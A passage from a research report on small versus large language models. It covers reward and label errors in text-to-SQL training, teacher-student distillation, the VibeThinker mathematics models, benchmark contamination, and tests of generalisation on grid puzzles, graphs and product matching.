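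Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, ran a smaller version of the experiment on more models. They took 600 training questions from BIRD, corrected 372 of them, and trained five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters on both the original and corrected sets. Models trained on the original set scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower. The test used Arcwise's corrections, so the result depends less on how one team corrects errors.

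### Rewards for wrong queries

Even when the reference query is correct, the reward can be wrong, because the program compares only the queries' results. In an example from the Thinking Machines article, the task is to find how much a customer named Lucas Wyldbore spends on an average order of books. The reference query adds up the prices within each order and then averages the totals, while the model's query averages the prices of the individual books.

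Suppose Lucas has placed two orders, one for a $10 book and one for a $20 book (the prices are invented). The average order total is $15. The wrong query averages the book prices instead, which also gives $15, so it earns the full reward. If the second order also included a $30 book, the order totals would be $10 and $50, with an average of $30, while the three book prices would average $20. In the benchmark's database, each of Lucas's orders contains a single item, so the two queries return the same result.

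To find out how often this happens, the researchers used VeriEQL, a program that checks whether two queries would return the same result on every possible database with at most two rows per table. In a pilot training run, 32.8% of the positive rewards went to queries that were not equivalent to the reference. The Thinking Machines article treats all of these as rewards for wrong queries, which is a little strong, because some queries may differ from the reference only on data that would never occur. For example, averaging the book prices would be harmless if a shop's software allowed only one book per order. On the other hand, the figure could be too low, because VeriEQL sometimes runs out of time before reaching a result, and searching larger databases could reveal more differences.

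The model could also earn a reward while ignoring the hint. One hint defines "sodium-free" as a sodium value of 0, but the model's query accepted anything below 5. If no recipe in the database has a value between 0 and 5, both conditions return the same recipes. In a pilot analysis, the researchers traced 24.2% of the model's failures to ignored hints.

They changed the rewards to address both problems. A query that matches the reference result but fails the VeriEQL check now earns 0.8 instead of 1. The model also loses 0.1 if it doesn't list what each hint requires, and another 0.1 if it doesn't check the finished query against that list. With these changes, Kimi-K2.6 trained on the corrected data improved from 88.55% to 91.37% accuracy, or about 14 more correct answers out of 498 questions.

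### Specialised models on the corrected test

The team also tested four models that other developers had specialised for text-to-SQL. Only the 7-billion-parameter Arctic-R1 is small in the sense used here; OmniSQL, XiYanSQL and Infly-RL-SQL have 32 billion parameters each. On the corrected questions, the specialised models trailed the tuned Kimi-K2.6 by 12.7 to 24.7 points, so the best of them scored no more than about 80%. Two frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5, scored in the mid-80s without any tuning on BIRD.

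Yao, Sun and colleagues, in *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1*, trained the 7-billion-parameter model with a reward that depends only on whether the query's result is correct. In the pilot run, many non-equivalent queries earned this kind of reward. The model's 28,000 training examples also include BIRD's original training set, so it was exposed to both problems, though nobody has measured how much each one hurt its performance.

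Complete systems built on specialised models did even worse on Spider 2. The first two systems in the table use XiYanSQL, and the next three use GPT-5.2, a general model. The last two are the researchers' own, tuned on corrected data and allowed five attempts per question.

| System | Mini-Dev, corrected queries | Spider 2-SQLite |
|---|---|---|
| CSC-SQL (32 billion, tuned) | 71.9% | 10.4% |
| Contextual-SQL (32 billion, tuned) | 75.1% | 11.1% |
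| SHARE (GPT-5.2) | 70.9% | 21.5% |
| GenaSQL (GPT-5.2) | 82.1% | 34.8% |
| OpenSearch-SQL (GPT-5.2) | 83.3% | 34.1% |
| ReViSQL-30B | 83.4% | 30.7% |
| ReViSQL-235B | 88.4% | 38.7% |

On BIRD, a buyer might accept CSC-SQL, which scored 10 or 11 points below the two better GPT-5.2 systems but cost about a twentieth as much per question. Contextual-SQL scored 7 or 8 points below them but cost at least six times as much. On Spider 2-SQLite, the tuned models solved about one question in ten, while the GPT-5.2 systems solved between a fifth and a third. ReViSQL-30B did much better, roughly matching OpenSearch-SQL on BIRD and scoring 3 points lower on Spider 2, at less than a seventh of the cost. Like Llama 4 Maverick, it uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token (3 billion of 30 billion), so it does about as much computation as a small model.

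The tuned Kimi-K2.6 did best. It reached 92.97% when it answered each question 16 times and took the most common result, at 12% to 15% of the frontier models' cost. The Thinking Machines article says this exceeds human accuracy, which BIRD's organisers put at 92.96%. But the human figure comes from BIRD's own test set, not the corrected questions, and the difference is far less than one question in 498, so it is fair to describe the model as level with people. As with Bridgewater's document tasks, Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in the result.

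Part of the fine-tuned model's lead over the frontier models may come from learning the annotators' conventions. Zhu and colleagues examined 64 of its remaining failures and blamed 44 on ambiguous questions. For example, "Fresno schools" could refer to the city or the county, and the model used the city when the answer key used the county. The frontier models presumably lose points in the same way, and they had no training examples showing which reading the annotators usually preferred.

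A model fine-tuned on corrected data can overapply a convention it learned there. Qwen3-235B learned from the corrected questions to search for text that contains a given value instead of matching it exactly. On one test question about black playing cards, the reference query used an exact match, but 93.8% of the model's attempts used the looser search. Asking the untuned model to reject queries that didn't fit the question reduced such mistakes and added 0.7 to 3.5 points across the tests.

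The smallest model trained on corrected BIRD data has 30 billion parameters, so none of these models was small. *Think2SQL* (2025) describes a 4-billion-parameter model as competitive with OpenAI's o3, which would support the case for small models. However, the reliability of such a claim depends on the benchmark's answer key, since correcting one changed the 16 systems' scores by anywhere from a 4-point drop to a 19-point gain.

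The nearest evidence on how wrong labels affect a small model comes from mathematics. Zhu and Kang trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math on problems whose answer key contained the model's own earlier mistakes. It earned rewards 149% higher than when it trained on correct answers, because it already tended to give those wrong answers, but its accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems ended 9 points lower. Across their mathematics tests, training with 10% wrong answers in the key lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points, and the drop grew as the share of wrong answers rose.

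## Learning from a larger model's answers: imitation chatbots and small mathematics models

People wrote BIRD's reference queries by hand, slowly and with many mistakes. A larger model can write training answers much faster. Llama 4 Maverick generated the examples for the small tool-selection models, and developers have used other large models to generate training data for chatbots and mathematics models. The first chatbots trained this way imitated ChatGPT's style but did not gain its knowledge. Small models trained on worked mathematics solutions now match far larger ones on competition problems, though researchers disagree about how much of this performance comes from memorization.

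### Chatbots that copied ChatGPT

In early 2023, several research groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's replies and concluded that the models had nearly caught up with it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested that conclusion in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on between 300,000 and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT text, most of it from conversations that users had posted online.

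About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitations' replies with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the imitations' replies as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on benchmarks of general knowledge, programming and factual questions, the imitations did no better than their starting models, and sometimes did worse. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about topics Wikipedia covers. ChatGPT scored 31%.

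| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| 6,000 factual questions and answers written by ChatGPT | 22% | 27% |

The models learned ChatGPT's style from the conversations. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, LLaMA did the same 13% of the time before training and 81% of the time after training on 150 million tokens, close to the 83% rate at which two separate ChatGPT replies to the same prompt agree. The share of replies in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When one imitation model was asked to compare two machine-learning algorithms, it gave an opening paragraph and a list, as ChatGPT had, but the content was completely wrong, which crowd workers without expertise could easily miss.

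The last row of the table is closer to the other cases in this report. The researchers gave ChatGPT a few sample questions from Natural Questions and had it write thousands of similar ones with answers. Training on these examples closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA and ChatGPT. The small model could learn to answer one kind of question from ChatGPT's examples, but could not learn everything ChatGPT could do. Gudibande and colleagues advised developers to build better starting models instead of collecting more imitation data.

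### Training on worked solutions

The 2023 conversations mostly gave a student model finished replies, which nobody had checked for correctness. Developers later began training small models on a large model's step-by-step solutions. Mathematics suits this well because a program can compare each final answer with the known one, so developers can discard solutions with wrong answers. A worked solution also shows the student model how to reach an answer, which a chat reply usually doesn't.

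Writing out the working also lets a small model use more computation on each answer. According to scores cited in *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gets 55.9% on graduate-level science questions when it reasons step by step and 41.7% when it doesn't. The paper also cites earlier research in which extra computation let a small model outperform one 14 times its size, though only on problems that the small model could already partly solve.

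### Distillation, step by step

In distillation, the larger model is called the teacher and the smaller one the student. The ordinary version has three steps:

1. The teacher solves a large set of problems and writes out its working.
2. The developer discards solutions with wrong answers.
3. The student goes through the remaining solutions token by token, and training makes each token the teacher wrote more probable. The less the student expected a token, the larger the change.

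A developer with full access to the teacher can also train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, but a developer using a commercial model often gets only its text.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* shows how much training data this can take. The company took the version of Qwen3-8B that had not been instruction-tuned and trained it on solutions to 400,000 problems. The model then scored 60% on the 2024 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Later gains took more training problems than early ones. Extrapolating the trend, the company estimated that reaching 70% would take about 2 million problems.

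Ordinary distillation trains the student only on the teacher's solutions, so the student never practises recovering from its own mistakes. If it makes an early slip that the teacher would never make, the rest of its solution is unlike its training data, and errors accumulate. This weakness matters more as solutions get longer.

On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the solutions. The idea goes back at least to *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), and it works like this:

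1. The student attempts a problem.
2. The teacher reads the attempt and computes, for each token, how probable it would have found that token at that point.
3. Each token gets a reward, and training makes tokens with higher rewards more probable.
4. The student, slightly changed, attempts more problems.

The reward for a token is

reward = ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 60% and the teacher gives it 5%, the reward is ln(0.05/0.60), or about −2.5. If the two probabilities are 90% and 95%, the reward is close to zero. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a 4-billion-parameter student answers a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as if it were arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The words that begin the wrong line of thought get large penalties. The wrong answer at the end gets almost none,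 because it follows from the earlier text.

Reinforcement learning, by contrast, would give the whole attempt a single score of zero. The company compares that to learning chess by playing alone and being told only who won. It likens ordinary distillation to watching a grandmaster play from positions a beginner rarely reaches, and on-policy distillation to having a coach grade every move.

Alibaba's Qwen team compared the methods on an 8-billion-parameter model. The second and third rows each start from the first.

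| Training | GPU hours | AIME 2024 | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | not reported | 55.0% | 55.6% |
| + reinforcement learning | 17,920 | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| + on-policy distillation | 1,800 | 74.4% | 63.3% |

In a similar experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, on-policy distillation raised a model's score on AIME 2024 from 60% to 70%. It used between a ninth and a thirtieth of the compute that ordinary distillation was estimated to need to reach the same score.

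Learning from a larger model is now a standard technique, and it accounted for part of the gain in Bridgewater's tuned model. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), Google trained Gemma 3 with a large teacher model, and Qwen3's smaller models learned on-policy from a bigger one. The "general" small models that have often beaten specialised ones in other fields have therefore already learned a good deal from larger models.

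### When a better teacher doesn't help

A higher-scoring teacher does not always produce a better student. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) took a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model that reinforcement learning had already improved and distilled it separately from two teachers. When the teacher was the same model from before the reinforcement learning, the student's score fell almost exactly to its old level, as expected. The other teacher, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored slightly higher than the student, but the student's score still fell to the same level, along almost the same curve.

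The two teachers came from the same family and had learned from the same kind of data, so they pushed the student toward nearly the same next tokens, even though one was much larger and more accurate. Their guidance overwrote what the student had learned by reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues conclude that a teacher must reason in a way compatible with the student's and offer something the student hasn't already encountered in training. In their other experiments, teachers with extra reinforcement learning passed on much more of their ability than teachers taken directly from the student's own training pipeline.

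The teacher's guidance is also uneven within a single solution. In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) measured whether following the teacher at a given token would raise the student's chance of reaching the right answer, by generating many continuations from that point and counting how many succeeded. Their score runs from −1, where the teacher's guidance points away from success, to 1, where it points directly toward it. For a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 on yes/no reading questions, the average was 0.058 on failed attempts and 0.001 on successful ones. Much of the disagreement between teacher and student concerns style, such as whether to write "four" or "4", and such differences may be nearly all that is left to correct when the student is already on the right track.

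Hugging Face notes that the teachers in many 2026 pipelines are no bigger than their students. In these pipelines, a lab trains separate copies of one model in mathematics, programming and other fields, then distils them all into a single model. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that what a teacher has newly learned matters more than its size.

### VibeThinker-1.5B

The best-known small mathematics model is VibeThinker-1.5B, from the Chinese social media company Weibo. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, which has 1.5 billion parameters and started from Qwen2.5-Math, which Alibaba had pretrained mainly on mathematics.

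The Weibo team first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, mostly from public datasets. It then kept the versions most likely to solve a problem at least once in several attempts, one version each for algebra, geometry, calculus and statistics, and averaged their weights. Developers usually keep the version that most often gets a problem right on the first attempt. The team chose differently because the next stage was reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen a correct solution that the model sometimes produces. A model that solves a problem in 30% of its attempts has about a 94% chance of solving it at least once in eight tries, which would give the training a correct solution to strengthen.

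The team also made reinforcement learning concentrate on problems at the edge of the model's ability. If the model solves a problem in a share p of its attempts, the problem gets the weight

w = e^(−λD), where D = p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p))

D is zero when p is one half and grows as p approaches 0 or 1, and λ sets how strongly D lowers the weight. When λ is 1, a problem the model solves half the time has a weight of 1, and one it solves 90% of the time has a weight of 0.69.

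The training took about 3,900 GPU hours, which would cost $7,800 to rent. That excludes the cost of pretraining the starting model and producing the worked solutions. The Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) in the table is another contest for secondary-school students. GPQA is a set of 198 doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA |
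|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math (starting model) | 1.5 billion | 6.7 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 16.4 |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 80.3 | 74.4 | 50.4 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 48.3 | 36.8 | 23.6 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 81.4 | 72.9 | 50.4 | 68.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 671 billion | 79.8 | 70.0 | 41.7 | 71.5 |
| o3-mini (medium effort) | not published | 79.6 | 74.8 | 53.0 | 76.8 |

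VibeThinker scored above DeepSeek-R1, a model more than 400 times its size, on all three mathematics contests. This is a harder comparison than most in other fields because R1 and o3-mini had been trained at length to reason through mathematics, unlike an untuned model given a short prompt.

The margins over R1 are small, though. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so VibeThinker's 4.4-point lead on the 2025 exam is little more than one problem, and its half-point lead on the 2024 exam is a fraction of one. Xu and colleagues averaged 64 attempts per problem, which removes most of the chance variation in the model's answers but not the effect of which 30 problems the examiners chose. They also took the other models' scores from published reports, where the settings may differ. It is therefore safer to describe VibeThinker as level with R1 than as better. Its training also included programming,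 but on one programming benchmark it scored 55.9 and R1 scored 65.9.

On GPQA, VibeThinker is far behind. Its gain from 16.4 to 46.7 is less informative than a comparison with the general 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, because guessing on the four-option questions would score 25, so the starting model must often have failed to give a usable answer. VibeThinker leads Qwen3 by 38 points on AIME 2025 but by less than 7 on GPQA, so the training mostly improved its mathematics.

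### The 3-billion-parameter successor

In June 2026 the same group published a larger version, described in *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They started from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for programming. This time several strong teacher models wrote the solutions, and the team kept more than one correct method per problem. In a second stage they trained only on hard material, keeping solutions of at least 5,000 tokens and problems that the older VibeThinker got wrong at least three-quarters of the time. They then used reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and science, in that order. Next they trained the model on correct solutions selected from each of those stages, and a last round of reinforcement learning taught it to follow detailed instructions.

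| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | Programming (LiveCodeBench v6) | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 80.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 62.0 | 76.2 |
| Gemma 4 | 12 billion | 77.5 | 72.0 | 78.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | not published | 95.1 | 84.8 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not published | 91.7 | 87.4 | 91.9 |

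The small model matches the large ones on the contest and comes close to them on programming. It still trails on science, where a general model with 4 billion parameters beats it by 6 points.

The team could raise the model's mathematics scores by using more computation. The model solves each problem 32 times, picks out five key claims from each solution and checks them itself. Each solution's vote has a weight of (c/5)⁵, where c is the number of claims that pass, so one failed claim cuts the weight to about a third and two cut it to less than a tenth. The answer with the highest total weight wins. This raised the AIME 2026 score from 94.3 to 97.1 and the HMMT 2025 score from 89.3 to 95.4, but the GPQA score only from 70.2 to 72.9. Repeated attempts don't help much when the model doesn't know a fact. They also reduce the computational advantage of using a small model.

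Xu and colleagues explain the pattern with their compression-coverage hypothesis. They argue that reasoning with checkable answers consists of searching, meeting constraints and correcting errors, and that a small model can hold a compact version of those skills. In their view, broad knowledge needs many parameters because it covers an enormous number of separate facts. Li reached a similar conclusion after testing factual recall in 93 models.

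The team's own two models fit that account less well. VibeThinker's GPQA score rose by 23.5 points between the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter versions, while Li estimates that doubling a model's size adds about 5 points on a test of obscure facts. The two tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but most of the gain on GPQA probably came from a better starting model and from training on science. Some of the first model's shortfall on science came from a gap in its training that could be fixed without adding parameters.

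Outside researchers have mostly found the training more interesting than the model. In *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, Raschka calls the architecture the least surprising part because it is an ordinary Qwen design.

Stronger models have since succeeded the large models in the table, and competition problems no longer distinguish well between the best models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes MathArena, a platform that tests models on newly held competitions. MathArena has retired a series of these tests because of saturation, meaning that scores are all near the top, and contamination. One of them was the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which was less than a year old. A small model that equals a frontier model on AIME has matched it on an exam where frontier models already score close to the maximum.

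### Test questions in the training data

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions or their answers, which can let the model score well by recall alone. It is hard to avoid because developers pretrain on text from the web, where people post well-known benchmarks with full solutions.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, looked for contamination in the Qwen2.5 models, the family from which both VibeThinkers started. They gave each model the first 60% of a problem and let it continue. If a model wrote out the rest word for word, the problem was almost certainly in its training data. MATH-500, the first test in the table, is a widely used set of 500 competition problems.

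| Test | Rest of the problem reproduced exactly: Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| Minerva Math (2022) | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math also answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama, though some of the problems were cut off before the question. On LiveMathBench, which appeared after Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024, Qwen2.5-Math's rate fell to 2%.

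The collapse shows that the model had memorised MATH-500, but it doesn't show that the model can't do mathematics. Wu and colleagues found that it still solved many of the newer problems when it had the whole text. Age alone doesn't predict contamination, because the Minerva problems are years older than Qwen2.5 and the model could complete hardly any of them.

Contamination can also make useless training look useful. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, its MATH-500 score rose noticeably, but the same kind of rewards did not help Llama. They attribute the rise to a limit in the reinforcement learning algorithm on how far one update can move a token's probability, here 20% of its value in either direction. A token with a probability of 85% has an upper limit of 102%, which it can never reach, so random rewards push it upward on balance. Memorised answers consist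 largely of such tokens, so even random rewards strengthen the model's recall of those answers.

Other researchers think that Qwen2.5 is already strong at this kind of mathematics, and that even a meaningless signal can bring out an existing ability. Xu and colleagues agree and make several arguments in VibeThinker's defense. Qwen2.5-Math dates from September 2024, so its pretraining can't have included the AIME and HMMT problems of 2025. Before their training, it scored only 4.3 on AIME 2025, lower than one would expect if it knew the answers. They also removed any training example that shared ten consecutive words with a test problem.

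The argument about dates covers only the starting model. The team assembled its fine-tuning data later and published in November 2025, months after the 2025 contests, when solutions to those problems were already on the web. So the case depends on the ten-word filter, which would catch a copied problem but not necessarily a paraphrase. For example, a Chinese translation of an AIME problem would share no run of ten words with the English original. The starting model's low score doesn't help, because the question is what fine-tuning added. VibeThinker's 95.0 on MATH-500 is the least trustworthy score, given what Wu and colleagues found in a larger model of the same family.

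### Fresh problems and altered problems

One way around contamination is to change the problems. A MATH-500 question asks for how many whole numbers n above 1 the number 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Since n has to divide 24, the answer is 7. A tester could change the number to 2³⁶, which makes the answer 8, or keep 2²⁴ and reword the question to ask how many ways it can be written as a positive whole number raised to a whole power above 1. A model that understands the method gets all three versions right, while one that recites the original answer will also answer 7 for 2³⁶.

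A lower score on altered problems doesn't always mean that a model memorised the originals, because new numbers can make a problem harder. To see how much of the drop comes from difficulty, a tester also needs to test a model that couldn't have memorised them.

Wu and colleagues extended the idea of changing the numbers by generating whole problems at random. Each is an arithmetic expression of 1 to 20 steps, built from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes, so that the problems would be new to any model. Without further training, the Qwen2.5 models did worse as the number of steps increased, as would be expected if they were calculating the answers rather than recalling them.

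They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning on 700 of these problems and tracked its progress on 300 others with the same number of steps. With correct rewards, it improved steadily until it outperformed the starting model's best of 16 attempts. It made no reliable progress with random rewards or rewards for common wrong answers, and directly rewarding wrong answers ruined its performance. Llama also improved with correct rewards but never outperformed its own starting model's best of 16 attempts.

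This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a small model something it could not recall. However, the skill it taught was long arithmetic, and the test problems were exactly the kind the model had trained on. The experiment also does not settle the argument about random rewards. Ten-step arithmetic is harder for Qwen2.5 than MATH-500, so random rewards may have failed there because the model had less existing ability to bring out.

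To test VibeThinker-3B on new problems, the Weibo team used eight programming contests that the website LeetCode held between 25 April and 31 May 2026, just before the model's report came out in mid-June. Each contest had four problems, and each model tried every problem four times.

| Model | Correct submissions out of 128 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 128 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 127 |
| VibeThinker-3B | 123 |
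| GPT-5.2 | 122 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 111 |

VibeThinker-3B can't have memorised many of these problems, if any, and a model that depended on recall would have scored far lower. Four of its five failures came in a single contest, where 8 of the 14 models tested scored exactly 12 out of 16, probably because they all failed the same hard problem. There were only 32 different problems, and most of the models solved over 90% of them, so the test does little to show which is best.

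### Recall, a narrow skill or transfer

Recall of benchmark problems explains some of the published gains in mathematics, especially on MATH-500 and other old benchmarks. It can't explain the LeetCode results or Qwen2.5-Math's improvement on random arithmetic. On AIME, a few leaked problems could account for VibeThinker-1.5B's small lead over DeepSeek-R1, but hardly for a rise from 4.3 to 74.4.

Xu and colleagues call the LeetCode result out-of-distribution generalisation. The problems were new, but they were typical contest problems, self-contained and with answers a program can check, and the model had trained on a great many like them. The result shows that the skill carries over to new problems of a familiar kind.

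GPQA is the only real change of task in either report, and the evidence from it is mixed. VibeThinker-1.5B gained little on it compared with an ordinary model of its size. VibeThinker-3B did much better, but it was also trained on science questions, so its score doesn't show how much mathematics training alone helps with science. Xu and colleagues offered the first model as a demonstration, not for deployment, and say the second can't replace a large general model.

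Small models trained this way have probably learned to reason through contest problems at a level that seemed to need hundreds of billions of parameters as recently as early 2025. Neither contests nor GPQA can measure whether this reasoning also helps with problems that are badly posed or have no checkable answer.

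## Puzzles, graphs and product matching under controlled shifts

When NYU's hospital model was tested in Boston, the patients, the notes and the difficulty of the test all changed at once, so it is unclear which change lowered its score. With an artificial task, the experimenter writes the program that generates the examples and so controls exactly how the test differs from the training set. For example, a puzzle's rule can stay the same while its grid grows. The program can also generate unlimited new examples, which largely rules out contamination. The drawback is that the puzzles have no practical use, so applying the results to real work requires some care.

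### Grid puzzles in two sizes

ARC-AGI is a set of abstract puzzles. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow the same hidden rule, such as joining separate bars into one stack, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. An answer counts only if every cell is right. Each original puzzle has its own rule, so a model can't practise a rule on some grids and be tested on others. A newer collection, ARC-TGI, makes this possible. For each of 461 puzzles, it has a generator, a small program that makes new grids with the same rule but different colours, positions and sizes.

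In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) used these generators to train three small models of different designs. Qwen3-1.7B is an ordinary model with 1.7 billion parameters. T5Gemma, with about 2 billion, reads the prompt with one network and writes the answer with another. Qwen1.5-MoE has 14.3 billion parameters but, like Llama 4 Maverick, uses only some of them for each token, in this case 2.7 billion. All three learned from solved puzzles through supervised training, with no reinforcement learning. The team tried 624 combinations of training settings to find good ones for each model.

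On new puzzles from the families in the training set, Qwen3 got 54.4% right, the MoE model 32.8% and T5Gemma 21.1%. On the original ARC-AGI evaluation puzzles, none of the three got above 3.5% at any stage of training. Those puzzles are harder as well as new, so the low scores may not be due only to a failure to transfer. The researchers did not report a test on generators held back from training, which would have shown the effect of novelty alone.

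Their test of grid size is better controlled because the rules stay the same. They used 123 generators, with 50 training puzzles from each, and trained each model once on small grids (up to 15 by 15) and once on large ones (over 16 by 16).

| Model | Training grids | Score on small grids | Score on large grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | small | 68.5% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | large | 51.4% | 65.0% |
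| Qwen1.5-MoE | small | 53.1% | 12.7% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | large | 36.4% | 42.4% |
| T5Gemma | small | 64.4% | 5.9% |
| T5Gemma | large | 45.0% | 33.9% |

Qwen3 dropped 44.2 points when it was trained on small grids and tested on large ones, but only 13.6 points in the other direction. It solved 65% of large grids after training on that size, so it could handle them, but what it learned from small grids mostly didn't work on them. It may still have learned some of the rules, because a large grid takes a long answer and one slip fails the whole puzzle, even if the model knows the rule. Nishat and colleagues therefore say their results don't prove an absence of abstract reasoning.

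The models also learned unevenly, which the averages don't show. Qwen3 did well on roughly 50 of 191 puzzle families and scored close to zero on many others. The MoE model's score on familiar families rose from 33.7% to 59.0% when it answered with a Python function that carried out the rule, rather than with the grid itself.

### Graphs: the right order, the wrong numbers

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, like people joined by friendships. In *Generalization Boundaries of Fine-Tuned Small Language Models for Graph Structural Inference*, Podstawski (2026) trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters (Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Phi-4-mini) to read a graph as text and estimate twelve of its properties. These include density, the number of triangles, and the diameter, which is the longest of the shortest routes between any two nodes. The training set had 1,200 random graphs with 20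 to 30 nodes each, generated by three standard methods.

Podstawski scored the models mainly by rank correlation and R². Rank correlation measures how well a model orders the graphs, and a perfect order scores 1. R² measures how close the model's values are to the true ones. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always answers with the average scores 0. Suppose three graphs have diameters of 6, 8 and 11 and a model answers 4, 5 and 6. The order is perfect, so the rank correlation is 1, but R² is −2.

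| Test | Rank correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of graph, before tuning | 0.16 to 0.26 | −2.00 to −0.36 |
| Familiar kinds of graph, after tuning | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.97 |
| A recipe left out of training | 0.89 to 0.96 | 0.47 to 0.80 |
| Graphs of 140 to 150 nodes | 0.75 to 0.85 | not given |

The tuned models could still rank graphs five times larger than any in their training set, and graphs from a recipe they had never seen, though their numerical estimates held up less well on the unseen recipe. Results also got worse when Podstawski changed the input format. The table's results come from inputs that list each node's neighbours. When he listed the edges as pairs instead, which contains the same information, the rank correlation on the largest graphs fell to between 0.60 and 0.66, and R² on one left-out recipe fell as low as 0.06.

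The models failed to estimate a graph's chromatic number, the fewest colours needed to colour its nodes so that no two joined nodes share a colour. On a set of enzyme graphs, their estimates had almost no correlation with the true values even after training on other graphs from the same set, so the models failed to learn the task itself, rather than failing to transfer it to a different kind of graph.

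The models may need little understanding of graph structure for some of their successful rankings. Each prompt states the number of nodes, n, and edges, m, which determine the density, 2m/(n(n − 1)), and the average number of neighbours, 2m/n. Denser graphs also tend to have more triangles and shorter routes, so a model that used only the two counts could rank graphs fairly well on several other properties. Podstawski gives a similar explanation for one global property that the models estimated surprisingly well. The study shows how well small models' skills generalise, but it included no larger model, so it doesn't show whether one would generalise better.

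### Measuring transfer between product datasets

Matching records means deciding whether two descriptions refer to the same thing, for example whether two shops are listing the same headset. Although the data come from real shops, researchers can control the experiment by training a separate copy of a model on each dataset and testing every copy on all the datasets.

Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2024), in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Entity Matching*, did this with four product datasets and two datasets of academic publications. They measured transfer by comparing two gains on the same target dataset:

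transfer gain = (F_other − F₀) / (F_own − F₀)

F₀ is the untuned model's F1 score on the target. F_other is its score after training on a different dataset, and F_own is its score after training on the target's own training data. A result of 1 means the other dataset worked as well as the target's own data, 0 means it had no effect, and a negative result means it lowered the score.

Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B scored 53.36 on WDC Products (listings from many shops). Training on Abt-Buy (listings from two online shops) raised its score to 66.07, compared with 69.19 after training on WDC Products itself. The transfer gain is the first improvement divided by the second, 12.71 / 15.83, or 80%.

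Llama 8B averaged 59% transfer across the product datasets. Transfer was roughly complete from Abt-Buy (102%) and Walmart-Amazon (96%), and 72% from WDC Products. It was −1% from Amazon-Google, which lists software, but training on that dataset added only 0.84 points even on its own test. Excluding it raises the average to about 73%. GPT-4o-mini, which started from much higher scores, averaged only 15%.

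The ratio is misleading when F_own is close to F₀. Training on Abt-Buy added 10 points on Amazon-Google, while training on Amazon-Google's own data had added 0.84, so the transfer gain is nearly 1,200%. The gains in points should always appear beside the ratio.

The gains from fine-tuning on product data did not extend to academic publications. The Llama models trained on products scored an average of 11 points below the untuned model at matching publications, although the yes-or-no question was the same. On one of the two publication datasets, the model trained on Abt-Buy scored 42.9, compared with 67.7 for the untuned model.

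A small model with a high transfer gain can still score below a large one. On WDC Products, untuned GPT-4o scored 81.6, while Llama 8B scored 69.2 after training on that dataset. On the publication datasets, Llama models tuned and tested on the same dataset scored 97.4 and 93.0, and untuned GPT-4o scored 87.2 and 74.6.

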